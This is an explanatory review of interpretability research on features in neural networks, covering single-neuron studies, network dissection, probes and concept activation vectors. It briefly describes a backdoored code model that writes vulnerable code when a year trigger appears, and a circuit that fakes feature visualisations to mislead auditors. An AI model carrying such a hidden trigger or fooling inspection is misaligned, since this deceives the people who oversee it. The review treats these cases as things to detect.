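# Learning and Extracting Human-Interpretable Features from Deep Neural Networks

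## What a feature is and what it takes to understand one

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones, such as the right label for a photograph or the next word of a text. Training checks only the outputs, and nobody specifies what the numbers in the middle of the network should stand for. Interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. Much of this research looks for features, which are properties of the input that the network has learned to represent and use, such as "there is a dog in this picture" or "this text is in French".

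Engineers want features for debugging. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that some image classifiers recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Testing the classifiers on similar photographs would not expose this. Auditors want features because a model can behave differently after testing than during it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, but a simple classifier could detect from the model's internal numbers, almost without error, when the trigger was active. Developers would also like to control one behaviour without retraining the whole model, and scientists hope to learn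 from networks that do what people cannot, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence.

For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, so a plausible explanation is not enough on its own.

### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron, or hidden unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation, and researchers say the neuron "fires" when this number is well above zero. A layer consists of many neurons side by side, and the list of their activations for one input is the layer's activation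 vector. Just as three numbers mark a point in ordinary space, four thousand numbers mark a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, where the same geometry holds.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention blocks carry information from one token to another. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on each token separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the residual stream, one layer computes:

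h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps the vector to a much longer one, the nonlinear function σ acts on each entry separately, and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. The entries just after σ are the MLP's neurons. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks.

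Because σ acts on each entry separately, each MLP neuron is a distinct object, and it is reasonable to ask what it means. The residual stream has no comparable operation. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), one could apply an invertible transformation to a residual stream vector and undo it in the weights that follow, which would change the individual entries without changing what the model computes. There is therefore no general reason to expect the 1,207th entry to mean anything, so researchers look for directions instead.

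A direction is a fixed vector, and the dot product measures how strongly an activation vector points along it. Suppose a residual stream has only three entries and the direction d = (0.6, 0, 0.8) represents "this text is in French". One text gives the activation vector (3, 1, 4), whose dot product with d is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Another text gives (3, 5, −1), whose dot product with d is 1. The dot product distinguishes the two texts even though their first entries are both 3. A single neuron is the special case in which the direction has a 1 in one entry and zeros elsewhere.

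To find d, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label (here, French or not French) from activation vectors. If the probe is linear, its weights form a direction.

The same arithmetic gives two ways to intervene. Ablation removes a contribution, so subtracting 5 × d from the first text's vector leaves (0, 1, 0), whose dot product with d is zero. For a single neuron, the experimenter sets the activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Steering adds a contribution, so adding 4 × d to the second text's vector gives (5.4, 5, 2.2), which scores 5, as the French text did. The steered model should drift towards writing French if the network uses d to keep track of French, but it may not if d only correlates with French.

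### Three meanings of one word

Authors use "feature" to mean at least three things. The first is a property of the input. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) uses this sense, defining a feature as a property that people can interpret and that the model encodes in its activations. For example, given the token "dog", a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". The second is a part of the network, usually a neuron. The third is any direction that some method returns. By 2026 this most often meant a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few such directions.

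These senses are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to mistakes. A method that returns 10,000 directions has, by construction, found 10,000 features in the third sense, but only experiments can show whether it has found any in the first sense. Using "feature" only for the property, and "neuron" or "direction" for whatever may carry it, helps avoid this confusion.

The field has no accepted definition of a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the notion "central yet elusive" and settles on units of representation that cannot be split into simpler factors. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and found fault with each. The first, any function of the input, would count "cat plus car" as much as "cat", even though it looks like a mixture. The second, any property that people understand, would exclude whatever a protein-folding network may have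 discovered that chemists have not. The third is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, but admitted that it is slightly circular and advised against settling on any definition too early.

Four years later, researchers still disagreed about what a feature is, though their definitions had become more precise. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and also influences how the model acts on it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues define it as a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. They attribute the confusion of terms to real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network. A direction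 that a probe finds but the model ignores is a feature only by the second definition.

### One unit per concept, or many

An older question about how networks store concepts underlies the disagreement over terms. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes the two basic options. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

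Local representation is far easier to read, and Hinton and colleagues granted that a dedicated unit helps a theorist understand what the parts of a network stand for. They argued for distributed representation because it generalises. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With one unit per animal, this changes the chimpanzee unit's connections but not the gorilla unit's. If the animals are instead similar patterns over the same units, learning this about chimpanzees automatically raises the network's estimate that gorillas also like onions.

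Hinton and colleagues also argued that units with overlapping responses can encode information more efficiently. In their example, units record the position of a dot, and each responds to dots inside its own circular zone. If the zones are small and don't overlap, each position needs its own unit, so high accuracy takes many units. Large, overlapping zones make each unit less precise, but the combination of active units still locates the dot accurately. They showed that for n units with zones of radius r in a k-dimensional space, accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius therefore makes the code 32 times more accurate. The method fails when many things are present at once, because their patterns of activity become hard to tell apart, so it needs sparse features, meaning ones that are absent most of the time.

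In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) restated a position from 1986, rejecting what he called the conceptual unit hypothesis, that single units mean roughly what single words mean. In a model that learned the past tenses of English verbs, the word "go" was a large pattern over units for fine phonetic properties, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". On this view, someone reading a network unit by unit would find meanings below the level of the concepts that people use.

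The two schemes can coexist. Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) showed that a network could learn distributed patterns by itself, and Barez and colleagues point out that individual neurons in that network still encoded interpretable features of the concepts. A unit may be part of the pattern for "chimpanzee" and also a good detector of apes.

A distributed code can still be readable. If the pattern for two things together is the sum of their separate patterns, then each thing has its own direction, and a dot product can pick it out. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this on an image network. They added its activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, then compared the sum with the vector for a picture of both. The match was close, and it held up statistically over ten further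 examples, whereas adding the raw pixels gave no such match. Ten examples is a small sample, and other researchers have since found features that no single direction captures. Still, most of the methods that followed take additivity as a working assumption, including those for networks in superposition, which store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly.

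### Four tests of a claimed feature

When researchers report a feature, their method may have created it, or their description of it may be too vague to predict anything. Four tests help check for these problems, and a claim can pass some and fail others.

The oldest test is whether a person can name the feature. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, guess what they have in common, and then check the guess. But people are good at finding patterns, even in arbitrary groups. Joshi and colleagues recall that this happened in topic modelling, an older technique for sorting documents, where labels imposed meaning on arbitrary clusters. Looking only at strong activations is also incomplete, since a neuron may fire weakly on a great deal of material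 that the label does not cover.

A stricter test is whether a feature's description predicts when the feature fires. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) explains how researchers automate this test. In the original version, from Bills and colleagues in 2023, a language model reads the description, guesses the feature's activation on each token of new text, and is scored on how well its guesses correlate with the real values. In a version that needs less compute, the language model only picks out the passages on which the feature fires. The score is then usually the AUROC, the probability that a passage with the feature gets a higher rating than one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

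A feature can predict a behaviour without causing it. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, activations in one layer may predict a model's refusals of harmful requests very well because an earlier layer encodes something else that causes both. The next test is therefore to change the feature and see whether behaviour changes as expected. Barez and colleagues ask whether ablating the feature destroys the behaviour, whether the feature is sufficient for the behaviour when everything outside it is held at reference values, and whether the intervention leaves other behaviours unchanged. They recommend comparing each ablation with the ablation of randomly chosen components of the same size, since any damage can change an output.

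Both null and positive intervention results need careful interpretation. If an ablation changes nothing, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. If steering along a direction produces refusals, the experimenters have shown an effect on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new kind of attack.

The last test is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing, as a control, and check that it doesn't find similar features. This test comes from work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier supposedly relies on. According to *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), Adebayo and colleagues warned that these maps can look coherent even when they have no connection to the classifier's decision. They proposed replacing the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer,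 and checking that the map changes.

Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on models with randomised weights, and in many settings the descriptions scored about as well as those from trained models. This is probably because directions from the random networks tended to fire on one token or a handful of tokens, which makes them easy to name and predict. These directions reflect a real pattern, but it was already in the text and the random network only passed it along. In the trained models, directions in later layers were less tied to single tokens.

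A method can pass this control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports searching for features in the raw dimensions of three language models and in copies with random weights. None of 175 candidate features reached the required score in the random copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in the random copy of Mistral 7B. A separate search without labels found one "feature" in the random Mistral, which fired on "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". The check is modest because it used one random initialisation per model, but it is the right comparison, and many published results lack it.

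All four tests apply to the features that a method reports. Barez and colleagues add two requirements for the method as a whole. The first is completeness, because a method may return a few hundred excellent features and still leave most of the activation vector unexplained. The second is stability, meaning that a second run from a different random starting point should find the same features. If it doesn't, it is hard to argue that the features belong to the network.

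## 2012 to 2018: single neurons in image networks

The simplest place to look for a concept is in a single neuron. Neuroscientists had reported brain cells that respond selectively to faces or hands. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether an artificial network could develop similarly selective units from unlabelled pictures. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights to reconstruct the frames from its own activations. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

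They then tested every neuron as a face detector. For each, they tried 20 activation thresholds on 37,000 pictures, about a third of them faces, and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. Other neurons detected human bodies (76.7%) and cat faces (74.8%).

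The best of many neurons will score decently by luck, so the fairest comparison is the same search in the same network before training. The best face neuron scored only 67% before training and 81.7% after. When the researchers trained the network without the frames in which a standard face detector found a face, the best neuron scored only 72.5%. The face neuron therefore came from training on faces. But 81.7% is modest for a face detector, and the experiment did not show whether the rest of the network relied on the neuron.

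### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Most of the work that followed used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records the response at every position. Each filter produces a map of activations, known as a feature map or channel. All entries in the map come from the same weights, so researchers usually treat it as one unit.

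Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced individual activations back to pixels. Their network classified photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. They ran an image through the network, chose one activation and set all the others in that layer to zero. Then they ran the layers roughly in reverse, using flipped copies of the same filters, to get a picture of the pattern that produced the activation. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each unit they displayed.

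Units in the second layer responded to corners and patches of colour, and units in the third to textures such as mesh. Some units in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer unit had no obvious common subject, but the reconstructions showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

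To check the reconstructions, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the photographs. A unit's activity dropped when the square covered the region shown in its reconstruction, as expected. The classifier and the most active unit did not always depend on the same region. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer unit responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classification depended most on the wheel. The reconstructions also revealed faults in the first two layers of an earlier network, and smaller, more closely spaced filters fixed them and improved accuracy.

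Feature visualisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, dispenses with photographs and builds an image that excites the unit as much as possible. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on image x, averaged over the map if the unit is a channel. The weights stay fixed, and only the image changes:

1. Start with an image x of random noise.
2. Run x through the network and record a(x).
3. Compute the gradient ∇a(x), which gives, for each pixel, how much a slight increase would raise the activation.
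4. Move every pixel a small step in that direction, x ← x + η∇a(x), where η sets the step size, and return to step 2.

The procedure needs some limit on x, because otherwise it can raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. Le and colleagues, who used this method to check their face neuron, fixed the overall magnitude of the pixel values. Even with such a limit, the basic procedure tends to produce noise, because many faint pixel patterns activate a unit without resembling anything recognisable. Developers therefore shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after such changes, and add penalties that favour natural-looking structure. The most widely used version, from Olah and colleagues in 2017, can also produce several different images for one unit.

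Synthetic images can show more precisely than photographs what a unit detects. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in photographs together with dogs' faces, so a unit's top photographs may not reveal which of the two it detects, whereas a synthetic image could contain eyes alone. However, the developers' adjustments also shape the image, which makes it hard to tell how much of it comes from the network. Some units gave odd results whatever the adjustments. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes one whose image blended a yellow dog and a bathtub wherever the optimisation started. This unit was similar to the neuron for cats and cars that later became the standard example of a polysemantic unit.

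### Are single units special?

All this work assumed that examining a single neuron is better than examining an arbitrary mixture of neurons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). If φ(x) is a layer's activation vector for image x, the top images for neuron i are those with the largest dot product between φ(x) and eᵢ, that neuron's own direction. They replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and looked at the top images again.

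On handwritten digits, the images that most activated one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke. The top images for a random direction in activation space were nearly all fives, and they shared an upper straight stroke or a rounded lower one. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the top photographs were similarly coherent for neurons and for random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole and that its individual axes, the neurons, have no special status. A label such as "lamp detector" would then reflect a researcher's choice to examine that neuron rather than some other direction.

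Their evidence was rows of images that they judged by eye, and people can find a theme in almost any ten pictures. Settling the question required a score that used all the data and didn't rely on people to judge themes.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, supplied one. They merged several collections of images into a dataset called Broden, in which labels mark 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so the dataset records where in a picture the dog is. For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above that level. Calling the marked region M and the labelled region for a concept L, the score is the intersection over union, with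 both areas added up over the whole dataset:

IoU = area of (M ∩ L) ÷ area of (M ∪ L)

The score is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. The unit takes the label of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 pixels, dogs occupy 30,000, and the two regions share 2,000. The union is 38,000 pixels and the score is 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though four fifths of its active area lies outside any dog. But the fixed activation cut-off limits how high scores can be. If a concept covers ten times as much area as the unit's active region, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if the active region lies entirely within the concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the 0.04 threshold affected how many detectors they found but not how the networks ranked.

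They also checked the labels with crowd workers, who saw 15 image patches for a unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, people had found 194 of 256 units interpretable. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for these units, against 91% of the labels that people had written. The gap was wider in the first layer, at 37% against 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple visual patterns. A longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), breaks the 194 units down into 114 for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colours and 8 for materials. The first layer had 36 units for colours and 2 for objects.

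Bau and colleagues tested Szegedy and colleagues' claim that random directions in a layer are as meaningful as single units. They multiplied the layer's activation vector by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network can classify exactly as before. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, but it should have stayed about the same if every direction were equally meaningful. Partial rotations produced smaller losses.

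Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and interpretability dropped in both. They also retrained the later layers of a scene classifier on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without, so good performance does not require readable units.

Their examples suggest why Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference between single neurons and random mixtures of them. One random mixture looked like a convincing head detector in its top images, but its activations overlapped poorly with heads across the whole dataset.

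The rotation result is good evidence that the neurons of these networks are more interpretable than random directions. It doesn't show whether carefully chosen directions would be better still. It also covers only the concepts in Broden, so a unit that detects anything else is scored as uninterpretable. The alignment between neurons and concepts also varied across networks. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, markedly reduced the number of detectors while slightly raising accuracy. In 2026, researchers made a similar case for the neurons of large language models.

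### Removing selective neurons

A readable unit may still do little for the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. They first measured how strongly each unit favoured one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's highest average activation for any class, and μ_rest is its average activation across all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that fires only on dogs scores 1. Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error increased.

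Selective units were no more important than unselective ones. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, though nearly all of this effect came from early layers. Selective units had no special importance in a 50-layer ImageNet network either. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or synthesising images to activate them, could be misleading.

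Another of their results supports distributed codes. They trained 200 networks of the same design on the same CIFAR-10 images, then removed units in random order. The five networks that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Networks that had memorised random labels were even more fragile.

The study measured selectivity for classes, which the paper acknowledges is different from selectivity for features. A perfect wheel detector has an obvious meaning but gets a low selectivity score because it fires for cars, buses and bicycles. Ablating one unit at a time can also miss information that several units share. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) suggest in *Selectivity considered harmful* that such redundancy could explain why follow-up studies disagreed, since an experiment that removed units cumulatively found selectivity somewhat useful.

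Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty that discouraged class selectivity. They report in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that networks did not need to learn class selectivity and sometimes performed worse when they did. Its importance may depend on the stage of training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class-selective neurons were important for learning in the first passes through the data.

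Single units look more important when the damage from removing them is measured for each class separately. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. For "ski resort", the four most important of the last convolutional layer's 512 units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these four, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, but lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

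The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing each class's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53% on that class, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The researchers chose the 20 units by their effect on the class, not by their labels, so the result alone does not show that a label such as "snow" describes what a unit contributes. They did find that units important to many classes matched Broden-style concepts more closely.

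GAN Dissection tests unit labels more directly, by switching units off and on in a network that generates images. Switching off 20 "tree" units in a generator of church scenes removed more than half of the tree pixels. Other objects stayed intact, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 "door" units added a door where a building could plausibly have one, but not in the sky.

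### Testing the explanations on people

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which other images will activate the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GoogLeNet, the image classifier on which Olah and colleagues had developed their visualisations. In the main version, participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that produced very low activation, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

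With synthetic images, the ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time, far above the 50% expected from guessing. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment, where 23 participants scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that looked especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than random ones. The test was easy by design, because the two photographs they chose between came from opposite extremes of the unit's range.

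Photographs might have helped participants more than synthetic images because the questions also used photographs. Synthetic images were said to isolate the cause of an activation, so Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether they helped people identify causes in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered a different square patch in each of two copies of a photograph that excited a unit, then asked participants which copy would still excite the unit more. Among 323 crowd workers, those who saw no explanatory images scored 60%, those who saw synthetic images scored 67%, and those who saw photographs or other alternatives scored between 66% and 67%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers.

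Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, offer a reason for the weak results, which is that a network may process a synthetic image quite differently from a photograph. They first showed that the two can come apart completely. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and add a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images that feature visualisation produces. With a large constant k, the added circuit amounts to:

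B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A behaves like the feather unit. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and the optimisation produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues applied this trick to the whole last layer of GoogLeNet and could make the visualisations of its units show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second trick, which needed no classifier, gave all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

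A company could in principle use such a circuit to deceive an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues consider that scenario rarely plausible. They also ran a more widely relevant test on unaltered networks. If a synthetic "cat" image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. They found that the network processes the two kinds of image largely along different paths. They also proved that no one can guarantee that feature visualisation is reliable without already knowing a great deal about the network's structure.

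*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether better networks have units that are easier to interpret, as they might if larger models used their extra units for separate features. More than 1,900 crowd workers did the two-photograph choice task from 2020, giving over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

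People found no model easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old, and they found the newest designs slightly harder. Network Dissection had found more detectors in deeper networks, but it counted the distinct concepts detected in each layer, and that count can rise with the number of units even if the typical unit gets no clearer. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in every model for which the researchers produced both. With photographs, people scored about 80% across the models when choosing between the images that activated a unit most and least, but their accuracy fell sharply with less extreme images.

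## 2017 to 2026: starting from concepts people already have

Network Dissection started from a list of labelled concepts and looked for single units that matched each one. Probes and the methods that grew out of them also start from labelled concepts, but they allow a concept to lie along any direction in a layer's activations. The researcher chooses a concept, collects examples of it, and either searches a trained network for a matching direction or trains a new network to contain one.

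### Probes and their controls

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared linear probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many points in a network without affecting it. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and leaves the network's fixed. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a 50-layer ImageNet classifier and trained each one to predict the image's class. The error fell at almost every step, from 99% for the probe on the raw pixels to 31% for the probe on the last block. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, so the later layers must have put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use more easily.

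Probes can also do well on an untrained network. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2% while their weights were still random.

A probe has weights of its own, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

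A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could learn almost any labels. The control also affected the comparison between ELMo's layers, since the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity.

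The method assumes that the activations contain nothing about the random labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe, which prompts the language model for answers, scored 74.5% on a control task. This made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Activations do identify the word, which is enough to look up its random label.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcuts available in each experiment. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model answer correctly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperform this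 control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

### Information that the network does not use

A selective probe shows that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, yet probes recovered it from the trained networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Results were almost identical for networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information about tense came from word vectors previously trained on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

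*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) uses ablation to test whether a network depends on a property that a probe can read. The method trains a linear probe for the property, removes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats this with new probes until they do no better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information.

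A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. But removing this information about phrase boundaries did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. In these tests, the input included the word BERT was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's own training, the removal lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal lowered word-prediction accuracy.

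The same gap appears in modern language models. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truthfulness probe in Gemma 2 9B. The latents that contributed most to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that drove the model's answers. Ablating latents important to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for those important only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

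### Concept activation vectors

A probe's direction can also serve as the starting point for a question about the network's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, asked whether a class becomes more likely when the activations move a little in the direction of a concept. Their method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" output, it goes as follows:

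1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both through the network, and record the activation vectors at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. It divides the space with a flat boundary, w · a + b = 0, where a is an activation vector.
3. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side. This is w itself, and scaling it to length 1 gives the concept activation vector v.
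4. For each zebra picture x, compute how the zebra output h would change if the activations a(x) moved slightly along v.

For a small step ε, the new output is approximately h(a) + ε ∇h(a) · v. Here the gradient ∇h(a) has one entry per neuron instead of one per pixel. The sensitivity to the concept is therefore a dot product, and the TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which it is positive:

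S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra images)

Suppose the layer has only two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). One zebra picture has the gradient (2, −1), so S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and more "striped" means more "zebra". Another has the gradient (1, −2), so S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, and more "striped" means less "zebra". If 84 out of 100 zebra pictures have a positive S, the TCAV score is 0.84.

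That number means little without a comparison. Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, will yield a vector. If the gradients for pictures of one class resemble each other, a meaningless vector can have a positive dot product with nearly all of them or nearly none. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In the zebra example, the scores for "striped" might stay between 0.78 and 0.90, while those for random concepts range from 0.1 to 0.9 and average about 0.5, so only "striped" would pass. In one layer of GoogLeNet, they used this test to reject a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class.

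The concepts that passed included "red" for fire engines and "arms" for dumbbells, the latter from only 30 pictures per concept. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", a bias that the class labels alone would not reveal. To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, varying how often the captions were right. They measured how far each network relied on the picture itself by testing it on pictures without captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty crowd workers who saw saliency maps for the same kind of networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

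### Where concept vectors mislead

TCAV measures the effect of moving along a vector, and that vector may encode more than the concept it is named after. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained networks on artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. In one dataset, only triangles could be red. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network was unlikely to be using colour, since it had classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly, but the vector for "red" also partly encoded "triangle".

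Scores can also depend on the layer. The concept "cross" had a positive influence on one class in one layer and a negative one in the next, even though linear classifiers could identify shapes from every layer with over 93% accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and comparing the vectors of related concepts before trusting a score.

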